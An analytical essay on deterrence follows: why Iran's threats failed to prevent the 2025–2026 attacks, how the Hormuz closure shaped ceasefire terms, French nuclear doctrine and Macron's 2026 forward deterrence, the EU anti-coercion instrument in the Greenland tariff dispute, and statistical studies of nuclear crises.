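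When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped Israel, and the drones took hours to arrive. The October attack came with less warning and was more effective, although Nevatim air base kept operating. According to Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage*, Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argue that both attacks undermined the deterrent. In their view, American and Israeli planners learned more about Iranian missiles and tactics from these attacks than from satellites or intercepted signals. Israeli leaders had previously had to guess what a large salvo would do to their cities. The attacks gave them a good idea of the damage, which was much less than they had feared.

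Meanwhile, Israel destroyed much of Hezbollah's ability to retaliate. In September 2024 it blew up thousands of the group's pagers and radios, then killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and bombed its rocket stores. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire in November. In December rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria, which cut Iran's main land route to Lebanon. On 26 October Israeli aircraft had also hit Iran's air defences and missile factories, and Iran never retaliated for that raid.

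On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. Ostovar writes in *Tehran’s Hard-Liners Squandered Decades of Strategic Capital and Undermined Deterrence* that a few years earlier it would have been unthinkable for Israel to kill so many senior leaders almost at once. Hezbollah did not join the war. On 22 June American bombers struck three nuclear sites. Iran responded by firing 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, but it gave notice first and nobody was hurt. It left the Strait of Hormuz open, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. Anyone planning another attack could reasonably conclude that Iran would not carry out its most damaging threat.

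### The war of 2026

By early 2026 Iran looked weaker still. Its currency had collapsed in December, and in January its security forces killed thousands of protesters. The United States sent its largest force to the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over the nuclear programme when the attack began on 28 February. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), American officials wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon, and Trump also spoke of weakening the regime enough for Iranians to overthrow it. On the first day Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

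Iran fired hundreds of missiles and thousands of drones at Israel, at American bases and embassies, and at airports, oil plants and other sites in the Arab states of the Gulf. It also attacked merchant ships. About 3,000 vessels a month had been using the Strait of Hormuz, but within two weeks traffic fell to about 5 percent of normal, according to Oil Shock Monitor. Qatar shut down the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant after drones struck the site on 2 March. Iran attacked it again on 18 March in response to an Israeli strike on Iran's main gas field.

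Hezbollah resumed fire on 2 March, and Israel responded by invading southern Lebanon and displacing about a million people. The Houthis joined later and did more damage. In September they seized the Yemeni coast beside the Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and closed it to ships linked to Saudi Arabia. Attacks that month, which officials attributed to Iraqi militias, also shut the pipeline that Saudi Arabia was using to avoid Hormuz.

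Iran lost the most lives, with 3,636 dead by 7 April, 1,701 of them civilians. The Pentagon acknowledged 23 American military deaths by late October, and in November it told Congress that the war had cost at least $48.3 billion. That figure excludes repairs to bases, which American officials estimated at $5 billion or more. By April, analysts thought the United States had fired about a third of its Tomahawk missiles and more than half of its most capable interceptors. Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion* explains that interceptors are expensive and slow to build, while Iran can quickly build cheap drones.

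### Why the threat did not prevent the attack

The attackers probably expected less damage than they suffered. Iranian missiles could not reach the United States, and Israel had already seen what they could do to its cities. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, the Americans foresaw missile attacks on their bases in the Gulf, moved troops and equipment out beforehand and ran the war from elsewhere. It is less clear how long they expected the strait to stay closed. The potential gain also looked large, because a few weeks of bombing might bring down Iran's weak and unpopular government.

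Much of Iran's means of retaliation survived. Press reports in May, citing American intelligence, said that 70 percent of its missiles and up to 75 percent of its mobile launchers remained. The United States sank most of the regular navy, but Iran kept small boats and mines, which are enough to frighten shipowners. However, the defence analyst AJ Jaff estimated that Iran's launches of missiles and drones fell by 92 percent in the first ten days or so, perhaps because crews were hiding or saving their weapons. Hezbollah, which many Israelis had feared most, was too weak to deter anyone.

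Iran's record had lowered its credibility. It gave warning of its retaliation in June 2025, kept the strait open and did not retaliate for the October 2024 raid. But it had shown this restraint in response to limited attacks. In 2026 the attackers killed the supreme leader and called for an uprising, which left the Iranian leadership with much less to lose by retaliating fully and so raised its resolve. Iranian units could also act without detailed orders from Tehran. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries for the attacks on them and blamed poor communication, yet the attacks continued. An opponent that expected Iran to respond this way might have been more cautious, but Iran had done little to create that expectation.

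It was also never clear which attack would lead Iran to close the strait. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, describes Iran's usual method as small, ambiguous steps with no well-defined brink between peace and war. This method helped Iran to harass stronger enemies without provoking them too far, but it also made Iran's threat less clear. Israel also could not avoid damage from Iran's allies by leaving Iran alone, because Hezbollah and the Houthis were firing at Israel long before it bombed Iran.

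Israel's government did not consider restraint safe, because it regarded an Iranian bomb as a threat to the country's existence and a weakened Iran could be expected to rebuild. According to Defense Priorities, which opposes the war, Trump's first reason for war was also the nuclear programme, followed by Iran's support for armed groups. Its analysts think Iran arms itself mainly because American forces surround it. If so, each side was trying to become safer in ways that frightened the other. The immediate danger was smaller than Trump claimed, since American intelligence did not expect Iran to have a missile that could reach the United States before 2035. But fear of future threats drives preventive attacks, and Israel and the United States could attack while Iran was weak.

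Iran's threat was thus seriously weak on every condition except the survival of its weapons. Clearer warnings about the strait might have helped, though probably more with the United States than with Israel, which had more at stake in the nuclear programme and less in the price of oil.

### Whether the damage limited the war

A threat can fail to prevent a war and still help to end it. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 30 from a war and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the defender will close a strait, in which case the attacker would lose 100. The expected loss is only 20, so it attacks. Once the defender has closed the strait, the loss is certain. If the attacker loses 25 for each further month of closure and would gain 10 from another month of bombing, it does better to stop, provided that stopping reopens the strait. Hormuz was more useful to Iran during the war than a purely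 destructive threat would have been, because an agreement can reopen a strait but cannot restore a destroyed city.

Oil prices followed the fighting and diplomacy fairly closely. The Congressional Research Service gives these prices for a barrel of Brent crude, an international benchmark.

| Date in 2026 | Situation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Day before the attack | $72 |
| 31 March | Strait nearly closed | $118 |
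| 8 April | Ceasefire begins | $95 |
| 29 April | Iran and the United States blockading each other | $118 |
| 1 July | Two weeks after a memorandum to end the war | $72 |
| 10 September | Fighting has resumed | $108 |

The terms for ending the war are the strongest evidence that the damage mattered. Trump made the April ceasefire conditional on opening the strait, which had been open until he attacked. In the memorandum that he and Pezeshkian signed on 17 June, the United States promised to lift its blockade of Iranian ports, allow oil sales and release frozen funds at once. It also offered to end all sanctions and develop a $300 billion plan for rebuilding Iran as part of a final settlement. Iran promised its "best efforts" to let ships through, free of charge for only 60 days, and repeated that it would not build nuclear weapons. None of the terms that the Congressional Research Service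 lists limits Iran's missiles, which the United States had gone to war to destroy. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that the two sides left the nuclear programme to later talks.

Iran's neighbours also limited what the United States could do, though not consistently. In late March several Gulf governments reportedly urged Trump to keep fighting until Iran's leadership changed. In May Saudi Arabia reportedly refused to let the United States use its bases and airspace for an operation to escort ships out of the Gulf, and Trump suspended the operation after two days. By the end of June, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026), Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee. *The end of the American way of war?* (Talmadge and Karlin, 2026) concludes more broadly that American bases and surface ships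 close to an enemy are no longer safe from attack.

Other pressures make it hard to measure the effect of the strait alone. The United States was running short of munitions, partly because of Iran's drones. This may have persuaded Trump to cancel a large attack in August, although he said a deal was close. He also faced congressional elections on 3 November, and voters were unhappy about the war and fuel prices (Al-Monitor, *US signals progress in Iran talks to avert flare-up*, 2026). In October he promised not to resume strikes before the vote. His party lost both houses of Congress. Iran's actions in the strait had raised fuel prices, so Iran was partly responsible for the electoral pressure too.

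The June terms collapsed after tankers began to use a route close to Oman, outside Iran's control, and Iran attacked them. American aircraft struck back on 26 June and in greater force on 7 July, and the next day Trump declared the memorandum over. He restored the blockade and later added sweeping sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over* concludes from the collapse that control of the strait was Iran's main priority. This gave the United States a new reason to fight, because accepting Iranian control would leave it worse off than before the war. Iran's threat, which had helped to produce a ceasefire, was therefore also helping to prevent a settlement.

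Each government has since been trying to compel the other, which is harder than deterring it. In November the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described a state of "neither war nor peace" and a two-day plan to end it, according to Xinhua's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S* (2026). The United States would lift its recent sanctions and meet other commitments on the first day, and Iran would reopen the strait on the second. The United States did not accept the plan. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that by 4 December Iran was calling its seven conditions non-negotiable and the American blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. It also reported that a British naval monitor had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. In mid-November, commercial traffic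 in the strait was still about 65 percent below its pre-war level.

### Stopping short of the bomb

Many people have concluded that only nuclear weapons would have protected Iran. They contrast Iran with North Korea, and also point to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his weapons programme in 2003 and was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces. Others draw nearly the opposite lesson, that Iran provoked the attack by coming so close to a bomb. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran's threshold capability failed to deter major conventional attacks, and Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew.

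An unfinished bomb adds little to the damage an attacker expects but a great deal to the danger it sees in waiting. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by crippling a rival and counts the danger of the rival one day having a bomb as a loss of 50. Attacking is then worth 60, before subtracting the damage from retaliation. If a bomb could do damage of 200, but the attacker sees only a 2 percent chance that the rival could finish and use one after being attacked, the unfinished bomb adds 4 to the expected damage. If the rival already has a bomb and is 40 percent likely to retaliate with it, the expected damage is 80, which is more than the attack is worth.

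Even a finished nuclear weapon may not deter every attack. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at it in 2024. A few Iranian bombs might not have stopped Israeli raids on Hezbollah or on convoys in Syria. They would more likely have deterred an attempt to kill the supreme leader and bring down the government, as Powell's argument implies. North Korea also had the protection of artillery near Seoul while it built its first bombs.

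Iran would still have been vulnerable to attack while it was building a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when neither country was close to having a weapon. By 2025 Israeli intelligence could find Iran's top commanders and nuclear scientists at home, so it would have had a good chance of noticing a rush to build a bomb. Nuclear weapons might have deterred the 2026 attack, but trying to get them might have led Iran to be attacked sooner.

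The timing weakens the argument that the nuclear programme invited attack. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021, but Israel did not launch a major attack on its nuclear sites until 2025. In between, Hezbollah collapsed and Iran's missiles and air defences performed badly. Israel already had a reason to attack because of the nuclear programme, and Iran's weakness gave it the chance. Staying further from a bomb might not have kept Iran safe either. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, and international inspectors were reporting that it was keeping to them when Trump withdrew from the agreement. But the limits did remove the most urgent reason for an attack, and nobody attacked Iran's nuclear sites while Iran and the United States both kept to the agreement.

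A threshold strategy works best when opponents believe that a government will not build a bomb if they leave it alone but could build one if they attack. Iran did not convince Israel of either. As far as inspectors could tell, Iran did not build a bomb in the eight months between the June 2025 attack and the next one, but they had lost access to the bombed sites and could not confirm what had happened to the enriched uranium. In late October 2026 Iran rejected a Qatari peace plan and said its nuclear policy would not change.

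## Whether several weaker states can share one threat

Weaker states can do more harm together than any of them could alone. But when a joint threat has to be carried out, each state must decide whether to suffer for the others, and some may refuse. Iran had counted on its allies to add to the damage an attacker would suffer, but Hezbollah stayed out of the war of June 2025. French strategists argued about this problem in the 1960s over nuclear weapons. European governments faced it over trade in January 2026, when President Trump threatened them with tariffs to try to get Greenland.

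### One decision or several

Gallois thought allies could not share the nuclear risk or the decision to run it. He rejected the American guarantee because he thought a democracy would risk destruction only for itself, and the same reasoning applied equally to a French promise to West Germany. He and de Gaulle also opposed the Multilateral Force, an American plan of the early 1960s for a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, because France would not have controlled the missiles independently.

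Beaufre also wanted each government to control its own weapons, but he thought allies who did so protected one another. As Tertrais recounts in Sokolski's volume, Beaufre argued that the possibility of an early French strike made Soviet calculations less certain, since they otherwise depended only on how "reasonable" the Americans were. The French force thus restored to the American threat "the atom of credibility that it lacked". Hoell separates two effects of independent forces. Retaliation becomes more likely, because France or Britain might fire if the United States hesitated. Some weapons are also more likely to survive, because an enemy that destroyed one ally's weapons would still face the others'.

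The strength of a shared threat depends a good deal on whether the allies make one joint decision about retaliating or each decide separately. Suppose three governments would each be 40 percent likely to retaliate for an attack on any of them, independently of the others.

| Rule for retaliating | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|
| All three must agree | 6% |
| Two of the three must agree | 35% |
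| Any one may act alone | 78% |

Requiring everyone's consent weakens the threat, however many weapons the allies have between them, because each government gains a veto. Separate decisions strengthen it.

Gallois could reply that 40 percent is much too high for a government that is not itself under attack. If two of the three would never fire for a neighbour, their weapons add nothing to the third's deterrent. The three governments' choices are also probably related, since a Soviet victory that frightened one cabinet would probably frighten the next.

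Allies may also wait for each other. Beaufre thought that a French force would let the United States enter a crisis second, and he considered this an advantage for the Americans. But suppose the United States alone has a 20 percent chance of retaliating. Adding a French force with a 10 percent chance of firing raises the chance that at least one of them retaliates to 28 percent. If the French force leads Washington to hold back, so that the American chance also falls to 10 percent, the combined chance is only 19 percent, and half the risk now comes from the smaller arsenal.

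De Gaulle emphasised national defence in public, but in private he was closer to Beaufre's view. His secret instructions of 1964 told commanders that France should feel threatened as soon as an enemy entered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg. He had told President Kennedy that the Rhine was narrower than the Atlantic, so France was more closely tied to Germany's defence than America was to France's. A neighbour's threat to retaliate is easier to believe than a distant ally's because the neighbour might be attacked next.

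Many in France disliked the idea when officials stated it openly. In 1976 General Méry proposed moving tactical nuclear weapons to West Germany's eastern frontier if the Eastern bloc attacked. White called the row "an enormous theological dispute" in *France's credible deterrent*. President Giscard put Vice-Admiral Antoine Sanguinetti on the retired list for his part in the dispute.

### The trigger

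Some French leaders hoped their weapons would do more than add to Soviet doubts. If the Soviet Union invaded and the United States tried to fight without nuclear weapons, a French nuclear strike might draw the United States into nuclear war. French writers called this the trigger, or detonator.

It would have made a small force far more frightening. Let A be the damage that American retaliation would do, and t the chance that French use would bring it about. The expected damage is then

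s × c × (D + t × A)

If the French are 10 percent likely to retaliate and their weapons would do damage of 50, the expected damage is 5, too little to deter an attacker who values the prize at 10. If French retaliation is also 30 percent likely to trigger American retaliation, which would do damage of 500, the expected damage rises to 20.

The French argued about the trigger partly because they used one word for two ideas. Aron and Beaufre meant that the existence of French weapons, before any war, made the whole alliance more frightening to attack. The second, stronger idea was to fire them during a war to leave the United States no choice. Gallois attributed this second idea to Aron and Beaufre and opposed it fiercely, although his own 1960 book had discussed it at length as a justification for the British force. Aron said he had never embraced it, and Beaufre repudiated it. Michel Debré,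 de Gaulle's first prime minister, denied that it had any official value.

De Gaulle nevertheless believed in the harder version. In private he called the French force "the starter" and compared France to a man walking through an ammunition depot with a lighter, who would blow up first but take everyone around him too. As late as 1975, the army's chief of staff held that French tactical nuclear weapons should make the allies give up flexible response and return to massive retaliation.

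In this form, the trigger threatens an ally as well as an enemy. It works only if the United States cannot stay out of the war, but both superpowers would have had strong reasons to prevent American involvement. Moscow could have struck only France and told Washington it was doing so. The milder version required only that Soviet leaders be unsure what would follow.

NATO endorsed something close to the milder version in a declaration that allied ministers approved in Ottawa on 19 June 1974. France and the United States, which had quarrelled badly in 1973, were mainly responsible for it. NATO (1974) noted that two European members had nuclear forces "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own", which strengthened the alliance's overall deterrence, and called the contribution of American nuclear forces indispensable. The declaration did not mention a trigger, and France and Britain did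 not promise to use their weapons for anyone else. Hoell notes that NATO first explicitly adopted the language of separate centres of decision at its Warsaw summit in 2016.

### Forward deterrence

In his March 2026 speech, where he also announced a larger arsenal, Macron followed Gallois on who decides and Beaufre on what allies can gain. He called the policy forward deterrence, or *dissuasion avancée*. French governments had long said that their vital interests had a European dimension, but according to Fayet, attempts after the Cold War to discuss this with other Europeans often achieved little. This time eight countries accepted: Germany, Britain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Höller (2026) reported in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* that Norway also wanted to join and that by July there were nine.

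France's partners can bring non-nuclear forces to French nuclear exercises, take part in signalling (visible moves meant to warn an enemy) and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. Each consults Paris through a political group about threats, intelligence and how a war might escalate. ICDS's *Macron adds European flavour to French deterrence* (2026) explains that the partners don't have to help pay for the French force, but Macron wants them to strengthen early warning, air defence and long-range conventional strike.

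This differs from NATO's nuclear sharing, in which the United States keeps bombs in several European countries and some allies' own aircraft would deliver them if the American president authorized it. France does not plan to station nuclear weapons on its partners' territory, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). Ifri's *France has a new nuclear doctrine of ‘forward deterrence’ for Europe* adds that the French wording implies aircraft would deploy only in a crisis, which the English translation does not convey.

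Spreading French aircraft across the continent in what Macron called an "archipelago" would make them harder to destroy in a first strike. This would help France even if nobody believed it would fight a nuclear war for Poland. But a host country's airfields would become more attractive targets, and its government might refuse the aircraft in a crisis.

Macron kept the decision to fire, the planning and the definition of vital interests entirely French. He said that the constitution assigns the decision to the president alone, and that a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce the adversary's uncertainty. Another possible reason, suggested by the table above, is that a shared decision would give partners vetoes. In *The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence*, the French general Vigilant (2026) sees an advantage in keeping French weapons outside NATO's planning group, because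 Russia and the United States then cannot bargain over them.

The drawback for the partners is that France promises them nothing definite. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) lists preventing proliferation among the policy's aims, but a government that doubts France would act may still want its own bomb. It also has to consider that the next French president could reverse the policy. ICDS reports that Macron coordinated the speech with some partners to make a reversal difficult for whoever takes office after the 2027 election.

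Germany and France set up a nuclear steering group in March, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised that Germany would take part in French nuclear exercises within the year, according to Breaking Defense's *Macron calls to increase French nuclear arsenal, team with Germany and others*. In July a nuclear-capable Rafale fighter visited Nörvenich air base, near Cologne. On 20 October British Typhoons escorted Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike for the first time, according to Ruitenberg (2026), *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*. An analyst quoted there called this a revolution for a French force that had always operated alone.

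From 16 to 18 November, French Rafales and a tanker flew with Gripen fighters in northern Sweden, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur*. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and both defence ministries said the exercise was not aimed at any country (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*). Moscow still cannot know whether a French president would use nuclear weapons to defend Sweden. But Sweden has publicly associated itself with French nuclear forces, a risk few European governments wanted to take a decade ago.

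### The European Union's anti-coercion instrument

Nuclear weapons can't deter a tariff, because nobody would believe a threat to use them. In economic disputes, European Union members can instead retaliate together through the anti-coercion instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. The regulation gained some support because China blocked Lithuanian trade in 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name.

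The instrument applies when a country outside the EU uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. An ordinary tariff to protect steelmakers does not count, but a tariff meant to make Denmark give up territory very probably does, even before it takes effect.

The European Commission first investigates, normally for no more than four months. The member governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. They vote by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 members, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. If talks with the other country fail, the Commission chooses countermeasures, supervised by a committee of national representatives. Governments can move faster, but if they used all the time allowed, reaching the vote would take about six months.

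Besides tariffs, the EU's possible countermeasures include restricting imports, exports, services and investment, excluding foreign companies from public contracts, limiting their intellectual property rights and reducing their access to European financial markets. These options beyond tariffs matter particularly against the United States, which sells the EU more services than it buys.

However, Europe's response must be proportionate to the injury and take into account how serious the coercion is. Like the French standard of equivalence, this ties retaliation to what the victim loses rather than to what the other side hopes to gain. If a government does 10 units of damage to Europe to win a concession worth 30, retaliation that does 10 units of damage in return will not deter it.

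### Greenland, January 2026

Trump had long wanted the United States to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. On 17 January 2026 he announced a 10 percent tariff on goods from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Finland. It would begin on 1 February, rise to 25 percent on 1 June and last until the United States had a deal to buy the island. All eight countries had sent soldiers to Greenland, in most cases only a few.

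EU governments discussed two responses. Macron wanted to invoke the anti-coercion instrument, which the EU had never used. The quicker option was to impose tariffs on American goods worth €93 billion a year, including aircraft, cars and bourbon. The EU had prepared these tariffs during a tariff dispute in 2025 and then suspended them. The €93 billion is the value of the trade the EU would have taxed, and the damage would have been much smaller. If all the goods had been taxed at 30 percent, the highest rate on the list, and sales had not fallen, the tariffs would have raised about €28 billion, roughly a tenth of one percent of American GDP. Particular companies and states would have suffered much more than the country as a whole.

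On Tuesday 20 January, when American markets reopened after a Monday holiday, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 2.1 percent. It was the index's worst day since October, and its companies lost more than a trillion dollars in share value. The dollar also fell, and the US government's borrowing costs rose. The next day Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would not use force to take Greenland. A few hours later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he announced a "framework of a future deal" and withdrew his tariff threat. The S&P 500 rose 1.2 percent. EU leaders held an emergency meeting on Thursday, after Trump had withdrawn the threat.

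Several European leaders credited their own firmness. The EU had not voted for any retaliation by Wednesday, but the European Parliament had stopped work on a trade agreement that Trump wanted, and he could see the €93 billion list. Tuesday's market fall fits the timing better. Trump complained in his Davos speech that "Iceland", apparently meaning Greenland, had caused it, and in April 2025 he had paused much larger tariffs after trouble in the bond market. A sharp fall in Japanese government bonds also unsettled investors that Tuesday, so the dispute did not cause all the losses.

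Trump may also have stopped because he had got enough. The talks with Rutte covered Arctic security, his main public reason for wanting the island, and the United States already had a base there under a 1951 agreement with Denmark. Denmark insisted that its sovereignty was not negotiable. At home, some Republican senators objected to the threats, few voters supported taking Greenland, and the Supreme Court was considering whether a president could use emergency powers to impose tariffs. He may also never have meant to carry out the threat.

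These explanations overlap. Investors sold American shares partly because they feared a trade war, which would happen only if Europe retaliated. The European threat may therefore have worked mainly through the market, before any government had borne the cost of carrying it out. That is encouraging for a weaker coalition, but the coalition does not control the market. Deutsche Bank estimated that Europeans owned about $8 trillion of American shares and bonds, and some commentators suggested selling them. Most belonged to private investors such as pension funds, which did not take orders from the EU and would have lost money in a rushed sale.

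### Free riding and separate deals

Suppose ten states threaten a stronger one that wants a prize worth 45. Each can inflict damage of 6 on it, but would lose 4 by doing so. If all ten are certain to retaliate, the damage is 60 and the threat succeeds. Eight are enough, since they would inflict 48, but seven would inflict only 42.

A member that expects eight others to retaliate can stay out, save 4 and still be protected. If three members reason this way, nobody is protected. Members risk little by promising to take part, because they never have to carry out a threat that succeeds. They are more tempted to stay out when the threat looks likely to fail, or when they must spend money beforehand. Forward deterrence has this problem with air defences, which protect a neighbour's airfields as well as their owner's.

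The strong state can encourage defections. In the example, it needs only three of the ten to defect, perhaps in exchange for exemption from its tariffs, and can then take what it wants from the rest. Since nobody wants to be among the last seven, each member has a reason to settle early. Trump's list in January left out Italy, Poland and Spain, among others. Britain and Norway were on it but had no vote in the EU. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, argued against a trade war, and Britain had made its own agreement with Trump in 2025, with a general tariff of 10 percent, before the EU accepted 15.

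EU members cannot abandon a shared threat by negotiating separate tariff agreements, because the Commission conducts trade policy for all of them. But a government that has received a private assurance can still vote against retaliation, or abstain, which has the same effect under the EU's rules. Four or more members with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a decision, so Germany, Italy, Poland and any fourth member would be enough. The strong state gains little by winning over one small country, though that would be enough to block retaliation if the EU had to be unanimous.

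Retaliation also hurts some members of a coalition more than others. In January, Merz wanted to avoid escalation but said he understood why Macron favoured a harsher response, since American tariffs affected France differently. Germany sells far more to the United States than France does. France was cautious in 2025, when the EU considered taxing American whiskey and Trump threatened a 200 percent tariff on European wine and spirits. France, Italy and Ireland lobbied against including bourbon, and the EU dropped it from its April list of retaliatory tariffs. A coalition can compensate the members that suffer most, but it has to agree who will pay, preferably before anyone makes a threat.

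### An automatic response

Governments can agree in advance that a particular act will bring a particular response without another vote. No member then has to be the first to respond, and the strong state has less time to offer separate deals.

The agreement also changes what opponents of retaliation have to do. Suppose governments representing half the EU's population want to retaliate and the rest do not. Under the anti-coercion instrument, the EU would not retaliate, because the supporters lack a qualified majority. If retaliation were automatic unless a qualified majority voted to stop it, the opponents would also fall short, and the EU would retaliate without any government having changed its position.

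The €93 billion list worked a little like this. Its suspension was due to end on 6 February, and the tariffs would have taken effect the next day unless the EU acted. Trump made his threat three weeks before that date, apparently by chance, so the EU would have retaliated if it had done nothing. After he withdrew the threat, the Commission moved to extend the suspension for another six months.

An automatic rule does not increase the damage or share it more fairly. Members still have to define the trigger, and a strong state can stay just outside the definition by starting with a small tariff or presenting coercion as a safety inspection. The strong state can also answer the first round of retaliation with a second, and the members may not have agreed how to respond to that.

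Governments also cannot easily bind themselves, because they can usually suspend the rule after adopting it. The EU suspended its list in August 2025 after accepting American tariffs on most of its exports. Governments could make withdrawal harder by requiring a large majority or several months' notice, but each would then have to accept that it might one day retaliate when it thought it shouldn't. European governments could probably accept this more easily for tariffs than for nuclear weapons, because they can cancel a mistaken tariff and refund the money.

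## What comparisons of many crises show

Trump's retreat over Greenland and the long peace between France and the Soviet Union each have several possible explanations, and studying one case alone cannot show which is right. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing dozens or hundreds of confrontations. Some study who gets their way once a crisis has begun, and others study who gets attacked. A weak state that wants to be left alone cares mostly about avoiding attack, but the best-known studies are about who wins crises.

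### Does the side with more weapons win?

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) found that having more warheads than an opponent helps a state win crises. This challenges the view that extra warheads do little for the stronger side because, as de Gaulle said, a country can die only once. Kroenig split 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 2001 into 26 pairs of opponents, such as the Soviet Union and Britain over Suez, and recorded each pair twice, once from each side. In the resulting 52 observations, the side with more warheads won 54 percent of the time and the side with fewer won 15 percent. The pattern held after he controlled for conventional strength. Kroenig argues that the better-armed side will run a greater risk of nuclear war because it expects to suffer less in one.

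In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) objected that recording a crisis from both sides adds no information, since one side's victory is the other's defeat. They also objected to comparing the Soviet arsenal with those of Britain or France alone, since the United States had promised to defend both. In 1961 the Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States but got its way over the Berlin Wall, which counts against Kroenig. But it had more than Britain or France, so splitting the crisis into pairs of countries also produced four observations in his favour. Once they allowed for alliances, the effect of superiority disappeared.

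The side with more weapons won 10 of the 20 crises, a clear lead over the side with fewer, which won only two (over the Berlin Wall and over Angola in 1975). In an earlier post, Sechser and Fuhrmann compared winning 10 of 20 to a coin flip, which is misleading because the other eight crises had no winner.

The lead depends on some doubtful judgements, though. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, would leave out the Congo crisis of 1964, in which the United States helped Belgian troops rescue hostages and never confronted Soviet forces. They would count Korea as a Soviet success, because the Americans failed to make North Korea surrender. They call the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 a draw, because China may only have wanted to frighten Taiwan out of declaring independence. They also doubt anyone can say whether India or Pakistan had more usable weapons in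 1999 and 2001. Making the same changes to the list of 20 crises gives the right-hand column below.

| Result for the side with more nuclear weapons | Original list | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 10 | 6 |
| Lost | 2 | 3 |
| No winner | 8 | 8 |
| Neither side clearly had more | 0 | 2 |
| Left out | 0 | 1 |

Six wins to three could easily be luck. Higgins and colleagues also reran Kroenig's statistics without changing any crisis outcomes. In his version, there was about a 0.3 percent chance of seeing a pattern that strong if nuclear superiority made no difference. Correcting an error in the data raised this to about 4 percent, and using a method better suited to small samples raised it to about 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent cutoff. They also noticed that, with two exceptions, the side with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces, so it is hard to tell from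 the data which advantage mattered.

In their own analysis, states with a second-strike force were consistently more likely to win, and this result held up better than Kroenig's when they varied the method. They warn against relying much on it, because it comes from the same few crises. But it suggests that a small nuclear power gains more by hiding its weapons than by trying to match its opponent's total.

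Even if Kroenig is right, his finding barely weakens the case for proportional deterrence. Many of the crises were about things like a Soviet submarine base in Cuba or fighter aircraft for Nicaragua, and in none did the better-armed side try to conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. A government might run slightly more risk than its rival over a submarine base and still not dare to invade that rival. Kroenig's explanation also requires the larger arsenal to reduce the damage its owner would suffer, but it can't do that if the smaller arsenal is on submarines that nobody can find. In a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, Glaser argued that Kroenig underestimates how thoroughly the side with fewer weapons could wreck the stronger side's society. He added that in many crises between nuclear powers, nobody considered using nuclear weapons, so the number of warheads can hardly have decided the outcome.

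### Can nuclear weapons force concessions?

Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's study, examined more than 200 compellent threats, which demand a concession. They report that nuclear-armed states got their way 20 percent of the time, and states without nuclear weapons more than 30 percent.

They give two reasons why nuclear weapons help so little. A bomb cannot capture a province intact. Carrying out a nuclear threat would also bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps war, all over something the state making the demand has usually managed without for years. American threats failed against Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990 and 2003, and Serbia in 1999, although the United States had far more nuclear weapons than any of them.

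Kroenig (2013) replied that the data must be faulty, because almost nothing in them predicted success. Nuclear weapons, conventional strength and the stakes were not statistically significant in the main results. Only a show of force during the crisis was consistently significant. In some additional tests, militarily weaker states did better than stronger ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that Kroenig's own study had also found conventional strength and stakes to be poor predictors, and that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are surprising.

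Weak states' success is less surprising if they make threats only when they expect to win, while a superpower can risk failure. Kroenig rejects this explanation, but it is hard to rule out because nobody has a list of the threats that cautious governments decided not to make.

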